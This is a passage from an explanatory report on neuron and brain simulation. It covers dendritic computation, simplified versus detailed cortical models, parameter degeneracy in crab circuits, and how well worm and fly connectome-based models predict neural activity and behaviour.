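### What one neuron can compute

Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published an even simpler mathematical model of a neuron in 1943. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and fires if the total passes a threshold. *Single-Entity Spiking Neuron Models* (2026) explains that the dendrites in this model only compute the weighted sum. An integrate-and-fire neuron also keeps track of time, but it still adds all its inputs together at a single point.

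Poirazi, Brannon and Mel showed in *Pyramidal Neuron as Two-Layer Neural Network* (2003) that one sum is too few for some cells. Pyramidal neurons are the most common excitatory cells in the cortex and have long, branching dendrites. The researchers took a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal neuron from the hippocampus, activated dozens of its synapses in different arrangements, and looked for a formula that would predict how fast it fired. The formula that worked had this form:

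rate = g( Σ_j a_j · s( Σ_i w_ij x_i ) )

The inner sum adds up the inputs on branch j. The function s is an S-shaped curve, so a branch's output rises little with weak input, steeply with moderate input and then levels off. The outer sum adds the branches together, and g converts the total into a firing rate. Ten active synapses on one branch can therefore have a different effect from ten equally strong synapses spread over ten branches, whereas in a point neuron the effect would be the same. This is also the formula for a small two-layer artificial neural network in which each branch acts as one unit. It predicts average firing rates, so it doesn't show that two layers are enough to predict when each spike occurs.

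Gidon and colleagues (2020) recorded spikes inside the dendrites of pyramidal neurons in layers 2 and 3 of the human cortex, using tissue that surgeons had removed from patients' brains. The spikes were largest when the input only just exceeded the threshold, and shrank when it was stronger. *A Computational Perspective on NeuroAI and Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (2025) explains that one input can trigger a dendritic spike, while two at once can raise the voltage so far that the channels inactivate and block it. The dendrite then computes exclusive-or, a function that is on when exactly one of its two inputs is on.

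A neuron that fires when the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold θ cannot do this, whatever its weights w_A and w_B.

| Input A | Input B | Exclusive-or | What the neuron would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 ≤ θ |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | w_A > θ |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | w_B > θ |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | w_A + w_B ≤ θ |

Since θ is at least zero and each weight is greater than θ, the sum of the two weights is also greater than θ. The neuron therefore fires when both inputs are on, whichever such weights are chosen.

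Gidon and colleagues recorded the dendritic spikes directly but used a model of the cell to show how those spikes would let it compute exclusive-or. Nobody yet knows how much the brain relies on this ability. *Dendritic In-Context Learning in a Single-Layer Spiking Neural Network* (2026) treats the shape of these neurons and several kinds of dendritic activity as established, but notes that no one has directly recorded voltages in the upper dendrites encoding the details of a task in a living brain.

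A modeller who wants exclusive-or doesn't necessarily need a compartment model. Songting Li, David Cai and colleagues proposed a repair in *Dendritic computations captured by an effective point neuron model* (2019). They kept the point neuron but added a term for each pair of inputs that interact on the dendrites, with one coefficient per pair. In simplified form,

total input = Σ w_i x_i + Σ c_ij x_i x_j

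With both weights equal to 1, a coefficient of −2 and a threshold of 0.5, the total is 1 when exactly one input is on and 0 when neither or both are on, so it exceeds the threshold only when exclusive-or is true.

But a neuron with 8,000 synapses has about 32 million pairs, too many to measure one by one. A modeller would have to group the synapses by branch or calculate the coefficients from the neuron's shape. So a scan would still have to record where each synapse sits on the dendrites, even if the finished model had no branches.

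### Copying a single cortical cell

In *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020) trained artificial neural networks to predict the spikes that a detailed compartment model of a pyramidal neuron in layer 5 of the cortex produced in response to varied patterns of input. The networks passed the recent input through successive layers of filters, and the preprint reported that an accurate copy needed seven layers. A summary of the published version, ELSC's *Paper of the Month September 2021* (2021), gives a range of five to eight layers.

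Most of this complexity came from one type of synaptic receptor, the NMDA receptor. When the researchers removed these receptors from the compartment model and trained the networks again, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. An NMDA receptor responds to the neurotransmitter glutamate, but at resting voltage a magnesium ion blocks its channel. The channel passes much current only if glutamate is present and the membrane's voltage has already risen. Synapses active at about the same time on the same stretch of dendrite therefore strengthen one another's effect, so the neuron's response depends on where and when its inputs arrive.

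It would be easy to conclude that every cortical neuron is worth a deep neural network. However, the number of layers depends partly on the kind of network doing the copying. The filter-based networks had no memory of their own, so they had to work out the neuron's state afresh from a long stretch of past input. Spieler, Rahaman and colleagues (2023), in *The Expressive Leaky Memory Neuron*, gave their model an internal state instead. It contains a set of memory units, each of which fades at its own rate:

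m_new = κ·m_old + λ(1 − κ)·Δm, where κ = e^(−Δt/τ)

A small network with one hidden layer calculates the update Δm from the current inputs and the existing memories, and λ limits the size of the update. With a time constant τ of 25 milliseconds and one-millisecond steps, κ is about 0.96, so a memory loses half its value in roughly 17 milliseconds.

Spieler and colleagues trained this model on the same simulated cell, which received spikes through 1,278 input channels. They measured accuracy as the chance that a model scores a moment when the cell fires higher than a moment when it doesn't. Their target was 99.1%, which Beniaguev and colleagues had proposed as good enough. The filter-based network had needed about 10 million adjustable parameters to reach that target. An LSTM, a standard network with internal memory, needed 266,000, and the new model needed about 53,000.

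A second version, which started by adding up the inputs on each branch, needed only 8,104 parameters, and one variant reached the target with 5,329, or about four per input channel. This version works because neighbouring input channels in the data usually connect to the same branch, and it did worse when the researchers ignored that arrangement. This fits the two-layer formula, since adding inputs within each branch and combining the branches in a more complicated way was enough to predict individual spikes.

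Spieler and colleagues' model is still much more complex than an integrate-and-fire neuron. They found that it needed between 10 and 20 memory units to predict the cortical cell accurately, and that removing the hidden layer made the predictions much worse. When they fitted the model to an integrate-and-fire neuron instead, it predicted more accurately with only a few memory units. If each of the 8,104 parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition per step, the model needs around 16,000 operations per millisecond. That is more operations than one Hodgkin-Huxley compartment needs, but far fewer than a thousand compartments need.

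Both studies copied a compartment model of a neuron, so neither could capture anything that model left out. The simulated cell also had fixed properties, so the copies contain no rule for slow changes in channels and receptors. Spieler and colleagues add that their parameters don't explain the mechanisms inside the neuron, and that how large a model needs to be depends on how close a fit is required.

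A neuron's branches may matter more for learning than for producing its current spikes. Petrovici (2026), in *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, reviews models in which different compartments of a neuron hold different information at the same time. A synapse on one branch can then adjust its strength using a local error signal, which measures how far the neuron's activity is from what it should have been. Petrovici argues that such neurons can learn far more complex tasks than neurons whose synapses adjust using only the activity of the cells on either side and a general chemical signal. This argument rests on models, not on observations of a brain learning this way. If it is right, a reduced neuron could match a real one's current output perfectly and still lack the structure it needs to learn.

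### Replacing detailed neurons in a network

An error in a single neuron matters only if it changes what the network does. Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute in Seattle tested this with a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, published in 2020, which they built once with compartment models and once with point neurons. According to the Allen Institute's *About the model*, every neuron in one version has a counterpart in the other with the same position, inputs and targets. Both versions contain 17 classes of cell, represented by more than 100 neuron models, and the point-neuron version has 230,924 neurons. The researchers compared both versions with recordings from awake mice viewing visual stimuli.

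The two versions produced similar distributions of firing rates. This is good evidence that point neurons can reproduce some large-scale properties of cortex, but the test was fairly easy to pass. Two networks can have the same distribution of rates even if different neurons are active at different times. The researchers also adjusted the synaptic strengths to make the networks match the recordings, which could compensate for flaws in the neuron models. The dendrites in the detailed version only conducted current passively, so they couldn't produce the local spikes that Gidon and colleagues recorded. The comparison therefore can't show whether those spikes affect what a network does.

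Point neurons have been useful for more specific questions too. The Allen Institute's *Layer IV model of mouse primary visual cortex* describes an earlier pair of models, with 45,000 neurons each, that reproduced a variety of experimental results, including the effects of using light to switch chosen neurons on or off (optogenetics). *Modeling circuit mechanisms of opposing cortical responses to visual flow perturbations* used the larger point-neuron model to study why neurons in this area respond in opposite ways when the movement of a scene suddenly changes. Researchers are also basing point neurons on better data. In *From point neurons to biophysically detailed networks*, Herrera, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted them to recordings from a large collection of individual mouse and human cells whose shapes and gene activity were also available.

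The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland provided a more demanding test, because its detailed neurons had active dendrites. In 2015, Henry Markram and colleagues published a reconstruction of a small piece of the touch-processing cortex of a young rat. One column of it contained 31,346 neurons. When the researchers simulated the deflection of a single whisker, some neurons fired more, some fired less and some didn't respond, as in experiments on rats. Groups of three neurons also fired in repeated sequences similar to those recorded in rats. As the simulated calcium level rose, the activity changed from irregular firing to slow waves across the whole circuit.

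The reconstruction omitted glial cells, neuromodulators and lasting plasticity. It had no body and no connections to the rest of a working brain, so nobody could test whether it would recognise a touch or learn from one. It reproduced several patterns of activity found in cortex, but not what cortex does for an animal.

Rössert, Pozzorini and colleagues (2016), in *Automated point-neuron simplification of data-driven microcircuit models*, turned this circuit into a network of point neurons and recorded what was lost. A point neuron has no dendrites, so they first moved every synapse to the cell body. To allow for the distance that each signal would have travelled, they passed the synaptic current through a filter:

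τ di_soma/dt = −i_soma + w·i_syn

Here i_syn is the original current, i_soma is the current that now reaches the cell body, w shrinks the signal, and τ delays and spreads it. For synapses on the most distant branches, the signal had to shrink by more than 90%, with a τ of up to 35 milliseconds. Without the filter, on average fewer than half of the spikes in excitatory neurons coincided with those of the original cells, and the whole circuit switched to slow waves at a calcium level of 1.35 millimolar instead of 1.3. With the filter, the circuit switched at 1.3 millimolar again.

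The researchers then replaced each cell with an integrate-and-fire neuron that had 14 fitted parameters, including ones that changed its threshold and current after each spike. They fitted these neurons to activity at three levels of stimulation around an operating point chosen to resemble the state of a living brain. Near that point, the simplified network had a level of background activity similar to the original's and responded to input from a whisker in much the same way.

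The simplified network reproduced other results less well. When the researchers stimulated the fibres that bring signals from the thalamus, the response at the centre of the circuit was about 25% weaker than in the detailed version and spread much less to the edges. The correlation between groups of neurons fell off over 176 micrometres, compared with 284 in the detailed version. When stimulation was weaker than at the operating point, the simplified network was too active, and during slow waves it did not fall silent between bursts.

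Some of these errors may come from the fitting procedure. The fit failed for 6,412 of the 31,346 neurons, about a fifth, and the researchers replaced each with a model successfully fitted to another cell of the same class. As a result, some inhibitory neurons in the simplified network fired far too often. Rössert and colleagues also found that repeated spike sequences, which were rarer in the simplified network, became more common than in the original after a small rise in calcium, so better calibration might correct their frequency. Calibration seems less likely to fix the weaker correlations, because they persisted at all calcium levels except those very close to the switch.

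In this experiment, scale separation held over a limited range. The simple law G was roughly right for states near the operating point, but not for every state the circuit could enter. An awake brain doesn't stay at one operating point, so a simplified model would need simulated neurons that stay accurate across the brain's normal range of states, or a rule for changing their parameters when the state changes.

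### Many settings, one rhythm

A modeller who uses detailed neurons still has to choose values for their channels and synapses. A critic quoted in Nautilus' *The Big Problem with Big Science Ventures* warns that a large simulation will always require some guessing and could end up as complex as the brain but wrong. Stiefel and Brooks (2019), in *Why is There No Successful Whole Brain Simulation (Yet)?*, also give poorly known parameters as one reason simulations of mammalian brains haven't come close to explaining animal behaviour. They illustrate the problem with a far smaller system, the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters.

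The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the muscles of the animal's stomach. Neuroscientists know its connections well, and it keeps producing its rhythms in a dish. In one of these rhythms, the pyloric rhythm, three groups of neurons fire one after another in a repeating cycle. Researchers can therefore compare a model of the circuit with the rhythm the circuit produces in the animal.

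In *Similar Network Activity from Disparate Circuit Parameters* (2004), Prinz, Bucher and Marder simulated more than 20 million versions of a three-neuron pyloric circuit, each with a different combination of neuron properties and synaptic strengths. Most failed to produce a realistic pyloric rhythm, but a great many succeeded, and their settings differed widely. Two circuits could have almost indistinguishable rhythms even though a particular synapse was weak in one and strong in the other.

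This is encouraging for anyone trying to simulate human-like thought in general, because many combinations of settings may work and a modeller needs only one. The settings still have to be chosen carefully, because most combinations failed. Averaging measurements from many animals may not work either. Suppose a rhythm requires two conductances whose product is 100. One animal might have values of 2 and 50, and another might have 50 and 2. Both conductances average 26, and 26 times 26 is 676, so a model built from the averages would not produce the rhythm. Golowasch, Goldman, Abbott and Marder showed this in 2002 with a group of model neurons that all fired in the same pattern. A model neuron with the group's average settings fired in a different pattern.

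The same result is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a circuit's settings from its activity. If many combinations produce the same rhythm, nobody can tell from a recording of the rhythm which one the animal has. The difference matters when conditions change. Suppose each cycle of a rhythm lasts 1,000 milliseconds and consists of two processes. Warming the circuit by 10 °C makes process A three times as fast and process B one and a half times as fast. In one circuit, A takes 800 milliseconds and B takes 200. In another, A takes 200 and B takes 800. The cycles are equally long at the original temperature, but after warming, the cycle lasts about 400 milliseconds in the first circuit and 600 in the second.

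Marder's laboratory has found differences of this kind in living tissue. When the researchers warmed circuits from crabs, the pyloric rhythm sped up but kept its order across the temperatures the animals normally experience. At higher temperatures, rhythms that had looked alike broke down at different points and in different ways from one animal to another. Extreme acidity also revealed differences between animals.

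A human brain stays near 37 °C, so a model of one wouldn't have to work across a crab's range of temperatures. But the brain's chemistry changes between sleep and waking, and with stress, hormones and drugs. If a modeller fitted the settings to recordings from a single state, the model could work in that state and fail in the others. Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that passive recordings are often not enough to determine a model's settings, and that researchers also need to disturb particular neurons and measure the effects. For the settings inside a neuron, researchers could block one type of ion channel at a time and check whether the model responds as the living cell does.

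## Has the worm been reproduced from its wiring diagram?

Researchers have had a wiring map of the roundworm *C. elegans* since 1986, but models built from it reproduce only a small part of what the worm does. According to Asterisk's *We Can, Must, and Will Simulate Nematode Brains*, scientists have been trying and failing to simulate this animal for more than 25 years. Zanichelli and colleagues note that ordinary consumer hardware can run a model of the worm's 302 neurons, so computing power isn't the obstacle. Sceptics therefore cite the worm as evidence that a simulation needs more than neurons and their connections. How good this evidence is depends on what the map contains and what the modellers had to guess.

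### What the wiring diagram contains

Biologists in Cambridge, England, spent 15 years making the 1986 map. They photographed thin slices of worm with an electron microscope and traced the neurons by hand with coloured pens. The map showed about 5,000 chemical synapses, 2,000 connections to muscles and 600 gap junctions, channels that let current pass directly between cells. It combined slices from five animals. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* describes a major gap in its coverage of the nerve cord that runs along the belly. Researchers have since mapped about ten more worms. As many as 40 to 50% of the synaptic connections can differ, even between two worms of the same age and sex.

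Most of the worm's neurons probably don't fire spikes. Their voltages rise and fall smoothly, and they release more or less neurotransmitter accordingly. A simple model built from the connectome has one equation like this for each neuron i:

C dV_i/dt = −g(V_i − E) − a Σ G_ij(V_i − V_j) − b Σ N_ij s_j(V_i − E_j)

The first term on the right is the leak current. The second is the current through gap junctions, where G_ij is the number of junctions between neurons i and j. The third is the current through chemical synapses, where N_ij is the number of synapses from j to i, s_j is how much neurotransmitter j is releasing, and E_j is the voltage towards which that neurotransmitter pulls the receiving cell. The synapse excites the receiving cell if E_j is above the cell's present voltage and inhibits it if E_j is below.

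The connectome provides G_ij and N_ij, but not the strength of a single synapse or gap junction (b and a), the sign of each connection, the electrical properties of each cell, or how neurotransmitter release depends on voltage. Modellers have to get those from other experiments, guess them, or adjust them until the model behaves well.

### OpenWorm and BAAIWorm

OpenWorm, an open collaboration launched in 2011, is the best-known attempt to build a complete virtual worm. *The OpenWorm Project* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2015) listed reproducing the behaviour of a normal worm in a variety of environments as one of its long-term goals. The project's software connects a network of neurons to a soft body that moves through simulated fluid. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the software as modular, so that researchers can replace one part when better data become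 available.

Nobody had determined how much detail a model needs to reproduce the worm's behaviour, so the volunteers wrote software that can generate the same network with simple or complicated neurons (Gleeson, Lung and colleagues, 2018, *c302*). The complicated neurons need numbers for each ion channel. Physiologists had recorded only a few of the worm's channels, so the project took many of its values from similar channels in other animals.

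The OpenWorm model can crawl in a basic way. In the version that Zanichelli and colleagues describe, the simulated neurons drive the muscles without sensory feedback from the body. The model doesn't yet follow chemicals to food, seek out a preferred temperature or learn. Real worms do all three, and can learn, for example, to prefer an odour they have encountered with food.

Other models have included the whole nervous system but tested its behaviour less directly. *Learning the dynamics of realistic models of C. elegans nervous system* describes a network with all 302 neurons, each divided into compartments, and 6,702 synapses. To test forward crawling, the researchers stimulated a few touch-sensitive neurons and interneurons, and counted the model as crawling if most of the neurons associated with crawling became strongly active. This shows that signals reach the right cells, but not that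 the resulting muscle contractions would move a worm forward.

BAAIWorm, a simulation that Zhao and colleagues published in 2024, has a body that sends information back to the brain. The model's 136 neurons consist of compartments less than two micrometres long, with 14 types of ion channel, and its body has 96 muscles. As the simulated worm moves, the concentration of an attractive chemical around it changes, its sensory neurons respond, and it zigzags towards the source, much as a real worm does.

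BAAIWorm's builders fitted much of the model to data. Zanichelli and colleagues report that they checked five representative neurons against electrical recordings and set the other 131 by assigning them to functional groups. An optimisation procedure then chose synaptic properties that reproduced activity recorded from real worms, without requiring each synapse to have the sign (excitatory or inhibitory) that its neurotransmitter would suggest. The recordings give a correlation for each pair of neurons, from −1 if their activity always moves in opposite directions to 1 if it always moves together. The model's correlations had a mean squared error of 0.076, so a typical one was off by about 0.28 (the square root of 0.076). That is a moderately good match, but the builders had adjusted the model to achieve it.

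When the builders deleted the model's synapses or gap junctions, its overall activity changed and it moved forward less well. So the model depends on its connections, though connections with other strengths and signs might have produced the same zigzag. It covers less than half of the worm's neurons and one kind of behaviour, and its builders haven't shown that it can learn. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) classes it as a model of a specific behavioural regime, not a digital twin of the worm's nervous system.

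### Activating neurons one at a time

A more direct way to test the wiring diagram is to activate one neuron in a living worm and see which others respond. Randi, Sharma and colleagues did this for most pairs of neurons in the worm's head in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023). They bred worms whose neurons contained a light-sensitive protein, so that a laser could activate a chosen cell. A second protein glowed more brightly when a cell's calcium level rose, as it does during activity. Coloured markers identified each neuron. Every 30 seconds, the researchers activated one cell for 0.3 or 0.5 seconds and recorded the others.

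The team tested 23,433 pairs of neurons in 113 worms, covering 66% of the possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. Many other pairs gave results too inconsistent to classify. Neurons joined by a synapse or gap junction were more likely to affect each other than neurons several steps apart, as the wiring diagram would suggest. But a large fraction of directly wired pairs showed no functional connection.

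A signal can also travel through intermediate neurons, so the synapses between two cells don't by themselves predict how one will respond to the other. To allow for this, Randi and colleagues built a model of the whole network, with strengths based on synapse counts, signs estimated from gene expression and standard assumptions about the rest. They activated each neuron in the model and compared the predicted responses with the measured ones, using

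R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is a measured response, ŷ is the prediction and ȳ is the average measured response. Perfect predictions give an R² of 1. Guessing the average every time gives 0. The model's R² was below 0, so guessing the average would have been more accurate. The wiring did carry some information, because pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones.

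The researchers then used a computer to adjust the strength and sign of every connection to fit the measurements as closely as possible, without adding any connection missing from the map. The fit improved but was still poor, which suggests that wrong strengths and signs were not the only problem.

One possible reason is that neurons also communicate by extrasynaptic signalling, in which they release chemicals that diffuse to cells with which they share no synapse. Many of these chemicals are neuropeptides, small protein-like molecules stored in packets called dense-core vesicles. Randi and colleagues repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that lacked UNC-31, a protein that helps these vesicles release their contents. The mutants had proportionally fewer functional connections, though many remained. The wiring diagram predicted the mutants' responses poorly, but better than it predicted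 those of ordinary worms.

The neuron RID is a particularly clear case. It has only a few weak outgoing connections, and the model predicted that activating it would not affect three types of sensory neuron. In ordinary worms all three responded strongly, but in the mutants the responses were weaker or absent. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID makes, and the shortest wired routes from RID to them depend on single synapses that appear in only one of four connectomes.

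The team also searched the whole data set for pairs that were connected in ordinary worms and reliably unconnected in mutants, and found 53, about 4% of the 1,310 functional connections. This is probably an underestimate, because the search would miss any pair that communicates both through synapses and by diffusion. Signals between the 53 pairs took about as long as those between other pairs, and some neuropeptide signals acted in less than a second, so a modeller can't treat these signals as fixed over a few seconds, as one can with slower chemistry.

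These experiments have limits. The worms were held still, and the modified strain was slow even when free to move, crawling at 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres per second compared with 0.15 for normal worms. The poor predictions may also partly reflect the model's assumptions about timing and cell properties. But RID's effects and the lack of response between many wired pairs of neurons don't depend on the model.

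### A map of neuropeptide signals

Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023) estimated how many pairs of neurons could communicate by neuropeptides in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*. Their work extended a partial map from *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016). The worm makes more than 300 neuropeptides and has about 150 genes for receptors that may detect them. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues started from an earlier laboratory screen of more than 55,000 combinations of neuropeptide and receptor. They selected 92 pairings of a neuropeptide gene with a receptor gene in which the receptor responded to low concentrations of the neuropeptide. They then used gene-expression data to find which neurons make each neuropeptide and which have its receptor.

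The map links one neuron to another if the first makes a neuropeptide that the second can detect and the two are close enough. The stricter version requires their fibres to run in the same bundle, while the looser version requires only that they be in the same region of the body.

| Network | Share of possible links present |
|---|---|
| Chemical synapses | 2.5% |
| Monoamines, such as dopamine and serotonin | 2.4% |
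| Neuropeptides, same bundle | 34% |
| Neuropeptides, same body region | 44% |

Of the 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible one-way links between the worm's neurons, the synaptic network has about 2,300 and the stricter neuropeptide network about 31,000, nearly 14 times as many. Only 1,522 pairs have both kinds of link. Some neurons that look isolated in the wiring diagram are well connected by neuropeptides. The two CAN neurons, for instance, have no chemical synapses, yet a worm dies without them.

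However, the 34% figure is for links that could exist. Ripoll-Sánchez and colleagues inferred them from genes and tests in a dish, and didn't measure whether the neurons use them or how strongly. In Randi and colleagues' experiment, only 6% of neuron pairs passed the test for a functional connection of any kind. Many of the possible neuropeptide links may be weak, take longer than 30 seconds to act, or work only when the worm is hungry or asleep. Even a large number of weak links could matter less than a few strong synapses.

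### Missing chemistry or missing measurements?

One explanation for the slow progress of worm models is that the wiring diagram leaves out essential chemistry, and these findings support it. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no simulation of the worm yet accounts for neuropeptides. A model with only synapses and gap junctions would therefore get some responses wrong, including those to RID, however well its builders measured the synapses.

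The other explanation is that modellers never had the measurements they needed. They know the electrical properties of only a few cells and lack measurements of strength or timing for most synapses. Researchers couldn't activate chosen neurons in a worm with light until 2005, and no large data set yet records 90% of its neurons at once. Emmons (2024) notes in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits* that the purpose of many neurons is still unknown. Few people were working on the problem, either. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work directly on emulating any brain, and say that no single laboratory has all the skills a full worm model would need.

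A 2024 study by Simeon and colleagues suggests how much data might be missing. They trained artificial neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict each animal's future brain activity, without modeling its cells or wiring. The predictions were good for up to about 20 seconds. Extrapolating from how the errors shrank as they added data, they estimated that predicting 180 time steps of about 0.7 seconds, or roughly two minutes, would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

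Missing measurements probably explain more of the slow progress than neuropeptides do. OpenWorm was borrowing ion-channel values from other species, so it would have had trouble even if worms had no neuropeptides. The mutant experiment supports this, because the wiring diagram still predicted responses poorly after the mutation had disrupted much of the extrasynaptic signalling. But better measurements of synapses wouldn't be enough on their own, since predictions were still poor after the strength and sign of every connection had been fitted. The work on the worm is therefore good evidence that a connectome alone isn't enough to reproduce a nervous system, but weak evidence against a neuron-level model with measured properties, because nobody had the data to build one.

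A further result from Randi and colleagues suggests that such a model could predict much of the worm's neural activity. For each pair of neurons, they calculated a formula that predicts the second neuron's activity from the recent activity of the first, whatever route the signal takes. A simulation built from these formulas predicted which neurons would be active together in unstimulated worms better than the wiring-based model did. The simulation doesn't model neuropeptides separately, but the measured responses behind the formulas already include their effects. The formulas varied between trials and animals, though, perhaps because the worms were in different internal states. A model that works across states may also need to track neuropeptide concentrations. That could mean adding more than 300 neuropeptides and about 150 types of receptor, which is still far short of modeling every molecule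 in the worm.

Modellers can now also test their simulations against the measurements. In *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, researchers activated simulated neurons one at a time and compared the results with Randi and colleagues' map.

It isn't clear how much of this applies to humans. Randi and colleagues point out that diffusion works well in a very small animal, and that neuropeptides might act more slowly, weakly or locally in a large brain.

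### Collecting everything from the same worm

Existing data on the worm's molecules, wiring and activity come from different animals. As with the crabs' stomach circuits, a model that mixes data from different individuals may match none of them. Boyden and Körding's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* (2025) proposes collecting all three from the same worm, then repeating this for many worms.

Researchers would stimulate neurons in a living worm and record how the rest respond. They would then preserve the animal and examine it by expansion microscopy, which swells tissue so that an ordinary light microscope can make out very small structures. This would let them trace the worm's wiring and label its molecules. With both sets of data, they could work out how a neuron's molecules determine its electrical behaviour. To check the model, they would remove an ion channel from it and compare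 it with a real worm in which they had disabled the gene for that channel.

This project differs from OpenWorm mainly in that it would make the measurements the model needs, whereas OpenWorm assembled data that other scientists had collected for other purposes. It would still be difficult, partly because the worm's tough outer layer often keeps out the chemicals that label molecules, so expansion microscopy isn't yet reliable in this animal. In 2023, Haspel, Boyden, Körding and other colleagues proposed measuring how every neuron in the worm responds to its inputs, which they expected to take thousands of hours of experiments. Zanichelli and colleagues think a concentrated effort with steady funding could probably settle many of the open questions, including how much detail a model needs to reproduce the worm's behaviour.

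Papers from 2026 still describe the lack of data as a central problem. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026), which concerns running worm models on a chip designed for spiking networks, lists incomplete biological data among the main barriers to large neural simulations. In *Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026), Kording, Arkhipov and colleagues want to train a machine-learning system to estimate the properties of synapses and neurons from images that show their molecules. The system would give a range for each value instead of a single guess. It needs to learn from many examples in which researchers have both imaged the tissue and measured how it responds, and Kording and colleagues say no standardised collection of such examples exists.

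They suggest a first test on the retina and a whole-animal test on the worm. The worm test would measure whether adding molecular data improves predictions over the known connectome alone. They want researchers to publish the tests in advance and use interventions absent from the training data. If molecular data made little difference, the details that the connectome omits would matter less than the sceptics think. A large improvement would be harder to interpret, because the molecular data might only be helping to estimate synapse strengths, which a neuron-level model already includes.

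## What do models built from fly and fish wiring predict correctly?

Models of the fruit fly have predicted what individual neurons do better than models of the worm have, although the fly's brain has more than 400 times as many neurons and nobody has measured the electrical properties of most of them. A model published in 2024 predicted many of the fly's responses to taste and touch from the connectome, the sign of each connection and one adjustable number. Another model from the same year predicted how neurons respond to moving images, after its builders trained its unknown parameters on a visual task. In 2026 a company connected the first model to a virtual fly and announced that it had uploaded the animal, which started a dispute about what such a demonstration can prove.

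### A fly brain with one adjustable number

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, simulated 127,400 neurons from an adult fly's brain. They took the wiring from FlyWire, a connectome that researchers traced from electron-microscope images of a female fly. Every neuron in the model is the same leaky integrate-and-fire unit, with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. Its input is g, the drive that it receives through its synapses, which fades with a time constant τ of 5 milliseconds:

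τ dg/dt = −g

The voltage rests at −52 millivolts, and the neuron spikes when it reaches −45. After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, the spike changes g in each neuron it reaches by

w = W × (number of synapses) × (+1 or −1)

The connectome gives the number of synapses. The sign comes from software that infers each neuron's neurotransmitter from the microscope images. Shiu and colleagues treated neurons that release acetylcholine as excitatory and neurons that release GABA or glutamate as inhibitory. They took most of the other values from earlier studies of flies, so W, the effect of a single synapse, was the only number they adjusted. They set it to 0.275 millivolts, which made the simulated feeding response to a moderately strong sugar signal about 80% of its maximum.

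A single synapse has very little effect in this model. Solving the equations for voltage and drive shows that one spike arriving through N synapses raises the voltage by at most 0.043N millivolts. A resting neuron is 7 millivolts below its threshold, so it would take about 160 synapses for one spike to make it fire. If the sending neuron fires 100 times a second, about 50 synapses are enough, because the drive hasn't faded completely when the next spike arrives. Whether a neuron responds to a taste therefore depends on how many synapses converge on it and how active the senders are.

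Most of the tests concerned feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, a jointed feeding tube, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the tube's largest segment. The researchers made the model's sugar-sensing neurons fire and recorded which other neurons became active. When the sugar neurons fired 10 times a second, 45 neurons responded, and this rose to 455 at 200 times a second. The researchers then activated or silenced the most responsive neurons in the model one at a time to see which affected MN9. They compared the results with experiments on living flies, including some in which they used light to switch chosen neurons on or off.

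| What the model had to predict | Cases | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Whether known feeding neurons respond to sugar | 10 | 10 |
| Whether activating those neurons drives MN9 | 10 | 8 |
| Which neurons a fly needs for its response to sugar | 5 | 3 |
| Whether activating a cell type extends the proboscis | 106 | 101 |
| Whether silencing a neuron weakens the response to water | 11 | 9 |

Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, including some about grooming, 91% were right. That figure slightly overstates the model's accuracy, because in the test of 106 cell types, only 14 made the fly extend its proboscis. A model that always predicted no movement would have been right in 92 cases, or 87%. Shiu's model was right in 95%, finding 10 of the 14 types and raising one false alarm. Excluding this test, 84% of the model's predictions were right.

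Some predictions were unexpected. Ir94e neurons respond to low concentrations of salt, and earlier work suggested that they attract flies to salt. The model predicted that they would suppress feeding, but too weakly to stop a fly from responding to very concentrated sugar. It also predicted that bitter-sensing neurons would stop that response completely. Experiments on flies confirmed both predictions.

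In the fly's grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae, JO-CE and JO-F, connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. The model predicted that only JO-CE would strongly activate aBN1, and recordings from flies agreed. This couldn't have been predicted from the number of direct connections alone, since one group has 103 synapses onto aBN1 and the other has 78. In the model, JO-F doesn't strongly activate aBN1 because it also excites three neurons that inhibit aBN1, but nobody had tested that explanation in a fly when the paper appeared.

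The model's mistakes suggest what it lacks. All its neurons are silent until something excites them, so inhibiting one that receives no other input does nothing. Shiu and colleagues think this is why the model missed Phantom, a neuron that may cause feeding by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron. The model also failed to predict that flies need the neuron Usnea to respond normally to sugar. Disrupting a gene in Usnea that cells use to process neuropeptides had the same effect on the flies' response as silencing Usnea. So even a simple feeding reflex probably depends partly on chemistry that the model omits.

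Raising or lowering W by 30% reduced the model's accuracy only to 88% or 85%. The model did worse when the researchers changed the sign of some connections by treating glutamate as excitatory. Bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding, and the false-alarm rate in the test of 106 cell types rose from 1% to 16%. For these reflexes, then, a modeller needs to know which neurons connect, roughly how many synapses they share and whether each connection excites or inhibits, while the exact strength of a synapse matters less.

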